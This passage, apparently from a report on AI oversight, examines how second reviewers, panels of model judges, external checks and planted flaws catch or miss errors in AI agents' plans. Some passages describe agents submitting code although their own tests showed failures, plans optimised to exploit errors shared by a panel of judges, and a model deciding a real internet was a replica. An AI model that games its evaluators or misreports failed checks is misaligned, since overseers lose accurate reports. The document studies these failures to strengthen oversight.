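The rule for combining verdicts also matters. Nguyen and colleagues counted an error as caught if any model found it. Rao and Callison-Burch took the panel's middle verdict, so a judge who alone was right was outvoted. For plan review, the first rule is usually better for finding shared assumptions. If five models approve the account deletion and a sixth model's review raises a question about customers who connect through the interface, somebody should look up the answer, but a majority vote would ignore the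 question even though it was the only useful comment.

False alarms accumulate when any reviewer can object. If six reviewers each wrongly object to 5% of sound plans, independently of one another, 26% of sound plans will attract at least one objection. Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure false alarms in the experiment with inserted errors. But on a separate set of conference papers, the six models together averaged about 77 comments per paper, counting duplicates, and few people would read all of those carefully.

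The 83.3% may also be too high. One language model invented the errors and another filtered them, so the errors could lean towards the kind that models notice. That would be a serious limitation for finding assumptions that all models share, since a model is unlikely to plant a false belief it holds itself.

Human reviewers seem to notice different things from AI systems. On 70 conference papers, the two groups mostly commented on different paragraphs. People wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about a paper as a whole, such as comments on its novelty. Nobody checked which comments were right. Still, a reviewer who asks whether the company should be deleting these accounts at all is closer to finding the false premise than one who finds a mistake in the query.

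#### How many judges a panel is worth

When judges vote or average their scores, there is a simple way to estimate how much they add. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of φ, their average is about as reliable as that of this many independent judges:

effective number of judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)φ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation (φ) of 0.391 between the judges in a panel of nine models, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. At the same correlation, twenty judges would be equivalent to 2.37, and a panel of any size to no more than 1/0.391, or about 2.56. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

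For shared assumptions, the most important number is how many items every judge gets wrong, and you can't work it out from the correlations between pairs of judges. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* makes this point mathematically, and an extreme example shows why. Suppose two companies each have three reviewers and four equally common kinds of plan.

| Kind of plan | Reviewers who are wrong at company 1 | Reviewers who are wrong at company 2 |
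|---|---|---|
| First | Ann, Ben and Cal | Ann and Ben |
| Second | Ann | Ann and Cal |
| Third | Ben | Ben and Cal |
| Fourth | Cal | Nobody |

At both companies, each reviewer is wrong on half the plans and any two are both wrong on a quarter of them, so the correlation (φ) between any two reviewers' errors is zero. But all three reviewers are wrong together on a quarter of the plans at company 1 and on none at company 2. A team that wants to know how often all its reviewers are wrong together has to count those cases directly.

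*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) also gives a limit on the benefit of pooling, which is the share of items the best model gets wrong minus the share that every model gets wrong. For the six models reviewing papers, that is 28.4% minus 16.7%, or the 11.7 points they gained. The limit varies a lot by subject. On a mathematics benchmark, all the models failed on the same 5.2% of problems, but at least one of 52 models got each of 130 graduate-level science questions right. A team would still need a way to recognise which of the 52 was right.

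#### Agreement can't rule out a common error

Models can agree and all be wrong, though teams often treat agreement as reassurance and disagreement as a sign of trouble. Suppose five models each rate the account deletion plan 9 out of 10. The plan might deserve a 9, or it might deserve a 2 and all five ratings might be 7 points too high. The scores would be the same in both cases. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that, in general, no calculation based only on the judges' scores can detect an error common to all of them. Detecting one requires outside information or a further assumption about the judges.

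Their model divides each judge's error into a part that all the judges share and a part peculiar to that judge. With *n* judges, the variance of the average error is:

variance of the average = variance of the shared part + (variance of the individual part) / *n*

Adding judges reduces only the individual part of their error, not the part they share. Disagreement between the judges also depends only on the individual part, so a panel can be unanimous and badly wrong.

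Errors that the judges share become more dangerous when an agent writes many plans and submits the one the judges rate highest. Choosing the top score favours good plans, but it also favours plans that benefit from those errors. Revising a plan until a panel of models approves it has a similar effect, so that approval deserves less trust than approval of a first draft. Using several judges still helps a little. In Afrin and Shihab's test on school mathematics problems, choosing answers with five judges rather than one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points.

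### Different evidence or a different vendor

A second reviewer can also be shown different material from the first. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked three models from Google and Anthropic whether 1,100 claims were supported by a source document. Each model judged the claims once with the document and once without it. The researchers report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad claims a judge flags and the share of good claims it leaves alone. Discrimination is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so a judge performing at chance scores 0.

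| What the judge saw | Balanced accuracy of the three models | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | 0.565–0.587 | 0.13–0.17 |
| The claim and the document | 0.775–0.795 | 0.55–0.59 |

The choice of model made almost no difference, even though the most expensive model cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. The worst judge with the document easily beat the best judge without it.

Model reviewers often work without the documents they need to check a claim, and a wrong answer can look fine on its own. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that the passages it had found didn't say. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. Once it saw the passages, it noticed that one of them gave a price per square foot. Similarly, a reviewer who sees only a plan to delete accounts with no login for 12 months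 can't tell that 400 of them had traffic yesterday.

A reviewer without the right material can also make good work worse. Kumar and colleagues gave models instructions with several requirements, then had them revise their answers using a judge's comments. When the judge hadn't seen the instructions, the share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the models to revise without giving them comments raised it to 87%. A judge who saw the user's request but not the detailed constraints did nearly as much damage as one who saw neither. So a second model that reviews a plan without seeing the company's rules may lead the agent to change correct steps.

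Giving a reviewer more material doesn't always help. In a test with retrieved passages, a judge given only the three sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the source, found almost as many errors as it did with the full source. Passages from an unrelated question increased false alarms. Judges of news summaries lost most of the precision they had gained from the article when they also got a good human-written summary, apparently because they objected to any sentence the human summary left out. As with summaries, many different plans can be acceptable, so giving a second reviewer an old approved plan as a model could lead it to complain about harmless differences. If the old plan also counted logins, the reviewer could approve counting logins in the new plan, which was the only real error.

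The study has weaknesses. It is a company's own preprint, and the researchers found that only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the targets they had set. Some of its results depend on another model deciding whether a complaint matched a known error, though the figures in the table don't, because people had labelled every claim.

Different evidence therefore seems likely to matter more than a different vendor. The studies don't compare the two directly, since Kumar and colleagues never tested whether one company's model catches what another's misses, and pooling six models did help. But seeing the document helped much more than any difference between the judges, and adding another vendor's model can't fix the mistakes that models from different companies share. Anthropic's follow-up to its cybersecurity incidents also suggests this, because separate copies of Mythos 5 recognised signs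 of a real system more readily when they saw the tool outputs without the preceding context.

However, the reviewer's evidence has to differ from the agent's. A second model that reads the same outdated internal page will find the same false statement about logins. The table below is a rough guess at how four possible reviewers would do on the account deletion.

| Second reviewer | What is different | Chance of finding the 400 accounts |
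|---|---|---|
| Another engineer on the team, with the same documents | Very little | Low |
| A model from another vendor, with the plan and the same documents | Perhaps some habits of error | Low |
| The agent's own model in a new session, with the interface's traffic records | Evidence | High, if it compares the records with the list |
| The maintainer of the interface, who writes down what she knows before reading the plan | Knowledge | High |

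Somebody still has to think to provide the traffic records. A company could avoid relying on this by letting the second reviewer query every system that handles customer accounts, instead of giving it files the agent selected.

### Model critiques as help for a person

A second model can write a critique for the human reviewer, who then decides whether to approve the plan. This division of labour is attractive because the model is thorough and the person knows the company, but it works only if the person acts on the good points and keeps looking for problems the model missed.

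Nguyen and colleagues offer some evidence on how people respond to such comments. They put their review system online and analysed 1,360 reviews of 1,100 papers. Users liked 407 comments and disliked 283. A model classified 71% of the disliked comments as false alarms, trivial points or unreasonable requests for detail, and another 22% as correct points that the user had dismissed, although some of these were minor.

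These users evidently didn't accept everything the system told them. But they voted on only 2.5% of the comments, and most were probably researchers with a paper to defend, unlike someone reviewing an agent's plan. The votes also don't show whether the critiques helped, because there was no comparison with people looking for errors unaided. Clicks on the button for marking a comment as resolved are hard to interpret too. Users clicked it for 41% of the comments they disliked and 24% of those they liked, so many were probably using it to dismiss comments.

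A critique could lead the reviewer to defer to the critic, trusting it to have found every problem. Earlier experiments make this plausible. When Shi and colleagues' raters saw a model's candidate answers, they did worse on the questions the model got wrong, and the Magentic-UI interface with green ticks seemed to make people more confident when they missed errors. But those people saw answers and checklists, and a list of objections might instead make reviewers more suspicious.

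The effect on the miss rate would depend on how good the critic is and whether the person keeps looking for flaws after reading the critique. Suppose a person working alone finds 40% of flaws. With a critique, they accept 90% of its valid points. Of the flaws the critic missed, they find 40% if they keep looking and 10% if they rely on the critic.

| Critic | Person keeps looking | Person relies on the critic |
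|---|---|---|
| Finds 70% of flaws | 75% found | 66% found |
| Finds 30% of flaws | 55% found | 34% found |

With these invented numbers, a good critic helps even a person who relies on it, but a poor one can leave that person worse off than having no critic. The first column is probably optimistic, because flaws that a model misses tend to be harder for people to catch too.

The totals also don't show what happens to shared assumptions. If the critic assumes that everyone logs in, its critique won't mention the interface customers. For that flaw, the critique can only do harm, by stopping a reviewer who would have thought of those customers from looking further. To reduce that risk, reviewers could write down their own concerns before opening the critique. The critic could also list the records it consulted instead of reporting that it found no problems. If the list included the login table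 but no interface traffic, the reviewer would at least have a chance to notice that nobody had checked the traffic.

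## Testing assumptions against the world

Suppose the reviewer of the account deletion notices that nobody has looked at the interface traffic. She could ask another colleague whether customers use the service without logging in, or she could count the requests. Only the count is an external check, since its result doesn't depend on what anyone at the company believes.

### Why more agreement doesn't help

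An approval is evidence for an assumption only if the reviewer would be less likely to approve when the assumption is false. Say there is a 10% chance that "anyone who uses the service logs in" is false. By Bayes' rule, the chance after an approval is:

P(false | approval) = P(false) × P(approval | false) / P(approval)

A second reviewer who also takes logins for granted might approve 95% of the time whether the assumption is true or false. Because approval is equally likely either way, the chance stays at 10%, even after ten such reviewers approve. This is a practical consequence of Afrin and Shihab's result that judges' scores alone can't reveal an error they all share.

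Suppose that a search of the interface's records would find traffic 95% of the time if the assumption is false, and never if it is true. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the assumption is false drops from 10% to about 0.6%. If it finds requests from accounts with no logins, the assumption is false.

People and models can still explain a result away. One model in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations tested whether the internet was real and still concluded that it was a replica. Before running a check, it therefore helps to write down which result would stop the plan.

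### Counting the requests

The reviewer counts the requests that each of the 6,000 selected accounts has made through the programming interface in the past 12 months. She finds that 400 of them, or 6.7%, have made requests, and that these accounts are active every day. The query only reads data, so it can't harm anyone if she gets it wrong.

If the count had been zero, she should have been more suspicious. The interface's log might identify customers by access key instead of account number. A search by account number would then find no matches and seem to confirm that nobody uses the accounts. A simple precaution is to include an account that is certainly active, such as one the maintainer uses for testing. If the query doesn't find that account, it is broken.

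The agent's original plan would have passed a test for recent logins. The table compares that test with one based on traffic.

| Test | Original list of 6,000 | List without the 400 |
|---|---|---|
| No account on the list has a login in the past 12 months | Passes | Passes |
| No account on the list has an interface request in the past 12 months | Fails for 400 accounts | Passes |

The login test repeats the condition the agent used to select the accounts, so it can fail only if the query has a bug. It is a reasonable test for such bugs, but it can't show whether the query was the right one.

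### Dry runs, trials and stop conditions

A count of traffic requires someone to think of the interface. Some other checks don't, though each has its own blind spots.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only query | Whether a specific claim about the data is true | Anything nobody thought to ask about, or that no system records |
| Dry run, which lists the changes without making them | A wrong server, a wrong number of accounts, a name somebody recognises | Whether the listed accounts are in use |
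| Test that someone else writes from the requirement | A difference between two readings of the request | A mistake that both people make |
| Trial on a small, reversible portion | Harm from causes nobody predicted | Rare or delayed harm |
| Stop condition during execution | Harm that produces a signal early enough | Harm that produces no signal, or produces it too late |

To write a useful test, the maintainer should see the goal and not the agent's query. If she sees "delete the accounts that nobody uses", she might create an account that calls the interface daily but never logs in, and require the plan to leave it alone. She might test only the date calculation if she instead sees "delete the accounts with no login for 12 months".

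The company could test the original plan by suspending 60 of the 6,000 accounts at random and waiting for complaints. On average, four of the 60 would be in daily use, and there is a 98% chance that at least one would be. But the trial works only if someone notices the harm. If only a quarter of affected customers complained within a week, the chance of hearing from any of them would be about 64%. Even if none of the 60 turned out to be in use, others on the list still could be. If 5% of the accounts on the list were in use, a trial of 60 would miss all of them about 5% of the time.

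How much damage a stop condition prevents depends on timing. Suppose the agent deletes accounts in batches of 100 and stops when the interface rejects a request from a deleted account. If the agent waits a day before the next batch, the rejections arrive in time, and only the customers with active accounts in the first batch, about seven, lose them. If it runs the batches back to back, it could delete all 400 accounts before the first rejection. A rule to stop when somebody fails to log in to a deleted account would never trigger for these customers.

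After the count, a better plan might look like this:

1. Back up the data.
2. Select the 5,600 accounts with neither a login nor an interface request in the past 12 months.
3. Run the maintainer's test to confirm that an account that only uses the interface is not on the list.
4. Warn the owners.
5. Suspend 56 of the accounts for a week, then the rest for a month. Stop and restore access if a suspended account sends a request or its owner objects.
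6. Delete the accounts.

### Tests that repeat their author's mistake

Coding agents often write both a program and its tests, so the tests can repeat the program's false assumptions. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this effect in *On the risk of coding before testing*, using faulty programs that five language models had written for standard programming tasks. Each model then wrote tests, either in a conversation containing the faulty code or in a new one with only the task description. Tests written after the code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the description alone.

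Once a model could see the code, adding the task description made almost no difference. Asking it to reason step by step or check its own tests didn't raise its results to the level it reached with the description alone. With self-checking, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote nearly twice as many tests as it did from the description alone but still found fewer faults.

The likely reason is that the models expected the wrong answers. Tests written from the description often triggered the faulty behaviour less than other tests did, yet detected more faults. In the account deletion, the equivalent would be a test that passes when the query selects the account of a customer who uses only the interface.

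Both detection rates are low partly because Konstantinou and colleagues chose faults that were hard to expose. But their result fits the findings of *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), where only about 3% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code exposed the bug. Reasoning models tended to write more tests that treated the buggy behaviour as correct.

A fresh conversation removes the influence of the code, but the model can still misread the request. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) examined a sample of 100 invalid tests written by models. Of these, 28% required behavior that was not in the specification, and 15% were based on a misreading of the description. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that working from a written description improved fault detection, but people still had to check the expected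 results.

Other people wrote a project's existing tests, but they did so before the new request. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) examines changes that models wrote for open-source projects and reports incorrect ones among those that passed the projects' tests. In some of the incorrect changes it catalogues, the model had not altered the code at all. Old tests may well accept an empty change, because nobody has yet written a test for the new feature.

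### Twenty requests in a row

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how much an outside check helps an agent. Its benchmark, BOBA-Bench, consists of 280 chains of 20 coding requests each, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. An agent receives one request at a time, each in a new conversation, and works on the code as it stood after the previous request. After each request, the researchers run tests written by the projects' developers. The agent never sees the tests or their results. A chain is complete if the final code passes every hidden test.

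Ten agents completed 95% of requests on average when they worked on one request at a time, but only 51% of chains of 20 requests. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 67% of chains, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 39%. Much of the drop from 95% to 51% comes from compounding. If each request had an independent 5% chance of going wrong, an agent would get through all 20 without a mistake only 36% of the time. The agents did so in about 39% of chains, and reached 51% because they sometimes repaired an earlier mistake.

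Mistakes also made later work harder. After a mistake that nobody pointed out, the agents failed the next request 18 percentage points more often on average, partly because those requests were harder anyway. To check, Cuadron and Gupta gave three of the agents the same requests on top of the developers' own code, and the failure rates were 9 to 19 points lower. When an agent's earlier work had passed the hidden tests, it was nearly as good a foundation as human code.

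#### One message after a failure

The researchers then added an outside check. If any of the chain's tests failed after one of the first 19 requests, they told the agent that external verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the work before the next request. Average completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 points for GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, and was statistically significant for seven of the ten agents.

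The repairs sometimes broke working features. The share of chains in which a feature stopped working rose by 3 to 9 percentage points for every agent. The agents had to repair code without remembering how they had written it, and the message didn't identify the problem.

The two agents with complete results repaired more of their failures when the message named the failing tests. In one attempt, Opus 5.5 repaired 45% with the tests named and 17% without, while GPT-6.1 Sol repaired 37% and 13%. Repeating the vague message four times helped less than naming the tests once. So a reviewer who finds the 400 accounts should send the agent the list of accounts, not just a rejection.

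Agents did slightly better with a checker that often raised false alarms than with no checker. In a version of the experiment where agents kept their conversation history, the researchers also rejected some correct work at random. With a perfect checker, GPT-6 Astra completed 64% of 100 chains and GPT-5.6 completed 60%. When the checker wrongly rejected one in ten correct submissions, they completed 64% and 58%. When it rejected half of the correct submissions, they completed 53% and 47%, compared with 49% and 44% with no checker.

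#### Why the agents' own tests missed the mistakes

The agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but submissions that followed a passing run still failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. According to Cuadron and Gupta, the agents tested what they had written rather than what had been requested.

In one example, GPT-5.6 worked through a chain of requests on a library for building command-line programs. For the eighth request, it correctly added three labels that programmers can attach to a function to turn it into a command. The next request was for a way to combine the labels on one function. GPT-5.6, which no longer had the earlier conversation, looked through the project's history for behaviour it should preserve. It saw that the labels were new and concluded that they had no such behaviour. It redesigned them, tested them in combination, and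 submitted the work after everything passed. Two of the labels no longer worked by themselves, although the eighth request had required them to.

Four of the other nine agents, including ones from Anthropic and Moonshot AI, made the same mistake on their first attempts. An agent from another company could easily have approved the change. The hidden tests caught the mistake because somebody had written them for the earlier request.

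In at least 43 of a separate sample of 300 undetected mistakes, the agent's own test output had named a test that later failed, and the agent's last mention of that test still reported a failure. These agents had evidence of a problem and submitted the work anyway. A check therefore needs both somebody to run it and a rule for what happens when it fails.

#### Models reviewing finished code

Cuadron and Gupta also tested whether a model could replace the hidden tests. They collected 1,090 wrong pieces of code, 109 from each agent, and paired each with a correct version from another attempt by the same agent. Each of the ten models reviewed all 2,180 pieces without knowing which agent wrote them, and could write and run its own tests. The models were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

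The last column below is discrimination, also called Youden's J, for which 0 is chance.

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 |

None of the ten models did better than 0.15. GPT-6 Astra looks strict, but it rejected correct code about as often as wrong code, so its rejections carried almost no information. The wrong code in this experiment was unusually hard to recognise because an agent had already judged all of it to be finished. The models would presumably do better on more obvious errors, but these are the errors a second reviewer would need to catch.

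Nearly all the reviewers ran tests that exercised the code, but a reviewer's tests failed the wrong version and passed the correct one in only 2% to 13% of the usable pairs. When four models wrote tests from the specification without seeing the code, between 44% and 70% of their test suites rejected correct code by the original developers. Writing tests independently of the code is useful only if the writer also understands the requirement.

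#### Applying the results to plans

BOBA-Bench studies code, not plans, and has no human reviewers. Its hidden tests are a nearly ideal check on every request, available immediately, and few companies have anything like them. The tests also define what counts as correct, because a model wrote each request from them. The benchmark therefore can't show what happens when the person making the request holds a false belief, as in the account deletion. Then a harmful plan could pass even a perfect test of the request.

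Tests, like plans, can carry their authors' unstated assumptions, and the hidden tests had faults too. A model re-ran 1,733 failures whose cause was unclear and classified 795 of them, about a sixth of all failures, as caused by tests that were stricter than the written request or conflicted with it. No person confirmed these classifications, and another model or attempt had passed nearly all of the disputed requests, so the tests were rarely impossible to satisfy. Even so, the 51% probably understates how often the agents did what was requested.

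### Checks in a fly laboratory

Scientists have long had to decide whether a plausible result means what they think it means. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory whose members test how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary research tasks.

In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average the speeds for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the range the scientists had set in advance. They initially thought the agent had succeeded, and discovered the shortcut only when they examined how it had reached the answer. Passi and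 Singh describe the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

The range was an external check, but many wrong methods could give a result within it. A second set of recordings, in which the best-tracked fly was unusually fast or slow, would probably have exposed this wrong method. Similarly, if the company planning the account deletion expects about 6,000 unused accounts, a dry run that lists 6,000 will look reassuring even if it lists the wrong ones.

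Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. Ryo, the lead researcher, began by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. This check is easy and effective because the pattern comes from how flies walk, regardless of the method the agent chose. The interface traffic is useful for a similar reason, since customers' software sends requests regardless of how the company defines "inactive".

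A smaller error may not show up in the plot. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB, another programming language, numbers them from one. An agent that moves data between the two without allowing for this can shift every label by one video frame. If a leg is in the air for ten frames, the analysis would mislabel a frame at each end of the swing. The lines on the plot would still alternate and the code would run without errors. To catch the shift, somebody could pick a frame and check its label against what the leg is doing in the video.

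These cases come from close observation of one team, so they can't be used to estimate how often such errors occur. But they show that a check can be independent of the agent and still too coarse to catch a particular mistake. The leg plot can expose swapped legs or badly tracked positions, but a scientist will find a one-frame shift only if they suspect that the frames might not line up.

### Who chooses the test

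The laboratory team also argued about how much of the scientific method to include in an agent's instructions. Detailed instructions gave the agent the intermediate steps and some useful code. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that this could "smuggle a solution" into the test, so that success would show little about what the agent could do. With sparse instructions, the agent had to supply more of the method, which made its assumptions easier to see.

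People can build an assumption into a check in the same way. Suppose a company requires one external check before every deletion, and the reviewer who wrongly believes that all customers log in has to choose it. She might reasonably decide to verify that the login records are complete. She compares them with an independent count from the web server, finds no gaps, and approves the plan. Her check is external and its result is correct, but it tests only whether the records are complete, not whether all customers log in.

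A better rule is to start from the harm the plan could do and look for signs of it in a source the plan didn't use. The deletion could remove an account that somebody needs, so the reviewer would search every system that handles customer accounts for signs of use, including systems she considers irrelevant. The search doesn't require her to doubt that customers log in, but it does depend on a complete list of those systems.

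Even the revised plan assumes that nobody needs an account with no logins and no interface requests. But a customer might keep an account only because it holds seven years of invoices that a tax inspector could ask to see. That account would have no traffic, and its owner might not notice if it were suspended for a month. To find such customers, someone at the company would have to suspect that an unused account can still matter to its owner, and then ask owners what they keep in their accounts.

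## Measuring what a review process misses

A company that knows only that its reviewers approved 900 of 1,000 plans last year knows very little about how well they did. The reviewers may have rejected the only 100 flawed plans, or they may have rejected 100 sound plans and approved all the flawed ones. The approval rate is 90% either way, and it would be the same if they had rejected every tenth plan without reading any.

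Agreement between reviewers isn't much better as a measure. If two people review every plan separately and reach the same decision 95% of the time, they may both be good at the job or both wrongly believe that all customers log in. A manager who wanted more agreement might retrain whoever dissents most, who could be the maintainer of the programming interface. To find out what its reviews miss, the company needs cases where it knows the right answer from another source.

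### Planting known flaws

The most direct method is to mix plans with known flaws into the ordinary ones and count how many the reviewers reject. Each flawed plan needs a sound version that is otherwise as similar as possible, or reviewers may learn to recognise planted flaws by their style. For the account deletion, the flawed version would select accounts with no login for 12 months, and the sound version would select accounts with neither a login nor an interface request. Each reviewer sees only one of the two. The company must also ensure that approving a planted plan doesn't run it.

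Suppose reviewers judge 50 flawed plans and 50 sound ones. Their manager, disappointed by the result, tells them to be stricter, and they judge another 100 plans.

| | First round | After the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed plans rejected | 20 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Miss rate | 60% | 30% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 40% |
| J | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 |

The miss rate has halved, but the reviewers are no better at telling flawed plans from sound ones. They just reject more of both. In a year with 100 flawed plans and 900 sound ones, they would catch 30 more flawed plans and reject 270 more sound ones. That might be worthwhile for deletions, where a missed flaw could easily do more harm than nine needless rejections. But a manager who looked only at the miss rate would mistake the extra rejections for better judgment.

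With 50 plans of each kind, the test is also fairly imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for a J of 0.30 runs from about 0.14 to 0.46, so a small improvement would be hard to detect.

#### Planted faults in software and baggage

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces the use of planted faults in software to Harlan Mills, who proposed it in 1972. If testers find 15 of 20 planted faults, they have found 75% of them. If they also find 30 real faults, the program presumably had 40. This estimate works only if real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, and critics soon argued that planted ones are much easier. If the 30 real faults were only half of the total, the program had 60.

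Airports do something similar with threat image projection, which adds pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, bombs and knives to the images of passengers' bags. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners at a European airport rated 600 of these images. They judged 34% unrealistic, either because the object looked wrongly placed or because they thought no terrorist would hide a weapon there, as with a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats inside a bag.

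Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the projected threats, but Riz à Porta and colleagues think this probably overstates the share of real threats they would catch. They still consider the scores useful for comparing screeners, because those who do better on projected threats also do better in a certification test. Scores on planted flaws in plans are probably similar. They may be good evidence that one group of reviewers is better than another, or that a new procedure helps, but poor evidence that the company catches 88% of real flaws.

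Planting flaws can also change how people review. Screeners miss more threats when threats are rare, because they become less inclined to report one, and the projected images partly counteract this. That helps security, but a company that plants flaws for a month and then stops will have measured reviewers who were more alert than usual. It would be better to keep planting a few all year.

The United States has had trouble running such tests. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by Congress's audit office, found that nearly 14% of airports had submitted no results from projected images in 2013. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the screening, also had its airport staff run covert tests in which people tried to take prohibited items through checkpoints. When an independent contractor ran the same kind of test at 40 airports, the results indicated that TSA's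 figures had probably overstated its screeners' performance. A team that plants flaws in its own reviews could easily have the same problem, so somebody outside the team should choose the flaws and record the results.

#### When the planter shares the assumption

The bigger danger for plan review is that whoever plants the flaws shares the reviewers' false beliefs. An engineer who wrongly thinks that all customers log in will plant flaws such as wrong servers, missing backups and faulty date calculations, but won't think to plant one that counts customers by their logins. The reviewers might catch 90% of the planted flaws and still miss every plan that makes this mistake. A language model that invents the flaws can leave out the same one.

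Plans labelled sound can also be flawed. The same engineer might include the original account deletion plan as a sound one. When the maintainer of the interface rejects it, the scoring records a false alarm and her J goes down. Somebody should therefore check the reviewer's reason before counting a rejection as a false alarm.

TSA regularly adjusts its collection of images. According to GAO, staff may replace an image that nearly every screener catches with a harder one, and they may reassess an image that screeners often miss, in case it is unrealistically difficult. The second rule would be risky for plans, because a flaw that every reviewer misses may be what the company is looking for. A flaw that comes from a real failure should stay in the collection however often reviewers miss it.

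### Estimating the flaws nobody found

Planted flaws test reviewers only on mistakes someone already knows about. Capture–recapture, a method from biology, is meant to estimate how many unknown flaws remain. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* dates the method's introduction into software inspection to 1992.

To count the fish in a lake, a biologist catches *n*₁ fish, marks them and puts them back. Later she catches *n*₂ fish and finds that *m* of them have marks. If marked fish are as common in her second catch as in the whole lake, then *m*/*n*₂ = *n*₁/*N*, where *N* is the number of fish in the lake. Rearranging gives:

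*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

In an inspection, the two catches are the lists of flaws that two reviewers make separately. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12, or 25 flaws. Together the reviewers have found 20 + 15 − 12, or 23, so about two remain unfound.

Now suppose there are 15 more flaws that depend on an assumption both reviewers hold, such as that all customers log in. Neither reviewer can see any of them. The lists still contain 20 and 15 flaws with 12 in common, so the estimate is still 25, although the true total is 40. The reviewers think they have two flaws left to find when they have 17.

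The formula fails because it uses each reviewer to measure the other. The first reviewer found 12 of the 15 flaws that the second one found, so the formula estimates that she finds 80% of all flaws. That estimate doesn't account for flaws that neither reviewer can see, because all 15 were flaws that someone with much the same beliefs was able to notice.

A milder version of this happens whenever some flaws are harder to find than others. If two reviewers each independently find 90% of 20 easy flaws and 20% of 20 hard ones, each finds 22 on average, and both find the same 17. The formula then estimates a total of about 28 flaws instead of 40.

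#### How the estimates did in inspections

Briand and colleagues tested the method on requirements documents that professionals at a NASA centre had inspected. They combined the inspectors into many small teams and calculated an estimate for each team. Each document had between 15 and 29 known defects, so the researchers could compare the estimates with the true number.

For teams of two inspectors, the formula above typically gave estimates that were 45% too low, and a version for three inspectors gave estimates that were 34% too low. None of the methods tested was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors. For four or five, the recommended method allows some defects to be harder to find than others, and estimates of that type were typically within 5% to 16% of the truth.

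Briand and colleagues found that correcting for the bias didn't work for two inspectors. If past estimates were 45% too low, for example, the correction would multiply the next one by about 1.8. This scaling brought the average close to the truth but tripled the variance, and the corrected estimates for individual documents were often still far too low or now much too high.

Other studies generally find underestimates too. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute them to assumptions that software inspections don't fully meet. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models*, however, which used the natural defects in requirements documents from a university course, found that estimates were too low after one inspection but too high after two.

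A rough estimate of the total number of defects may still be good enough for deciding whether to inspect again. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) gives the example of a team that finds 20 of 30 defects and wants to find at least 57%, the average for inspections in an earlier literature review. If the estimate is 20% too low, the team thinks it has found 83% rather than 67%, but it is right to stop either way. In the paper's simulations, a slightly corrected version of the two-person formula led to better decisions than never inspecting again, which is what most organisations do. However, the simulations included only defects that each inspector had some chance of finding.

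Defects that neither reviewer can find make the decision about when to stop reviewing much less reliable. The two reviewers who found 23 defects and estimated a total of 25 would think they had found 92%. If the true total is 40, they have found only 57.5%. A team aiming for 70%, the higher of the two targets in the simulations, would stop too early.

More complicated statistics can't fully fix this. *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model* (2006) drops the assumption that inspectors work independently. But two reviewers' lists give only three numbers: how many flaws both found, how many only the first found, and how many only the second found. Those are just enough to estimate the total number of flaws and each reviewer's chance of finding one, but not how much the reviewers' blind spots overlap. Adding reviewers gives more numbers,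 but a flaw that none of them can see won't appear on any list.

The estimate is therefore most useful as a warning, and a low one is not much reassurance. If the reviewers had both found only six of the same flaws instead of 12, the estimate would be 50, and they would have good reason to keep looking. A single plan may also contain only one or two flaws, so a team would have to combine the lists from many plans. Somebody would then have to confirm that each flaw is real and that two differently worded comments don't describe the same one.

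### Scoring the agent and the reviewer on the same cases

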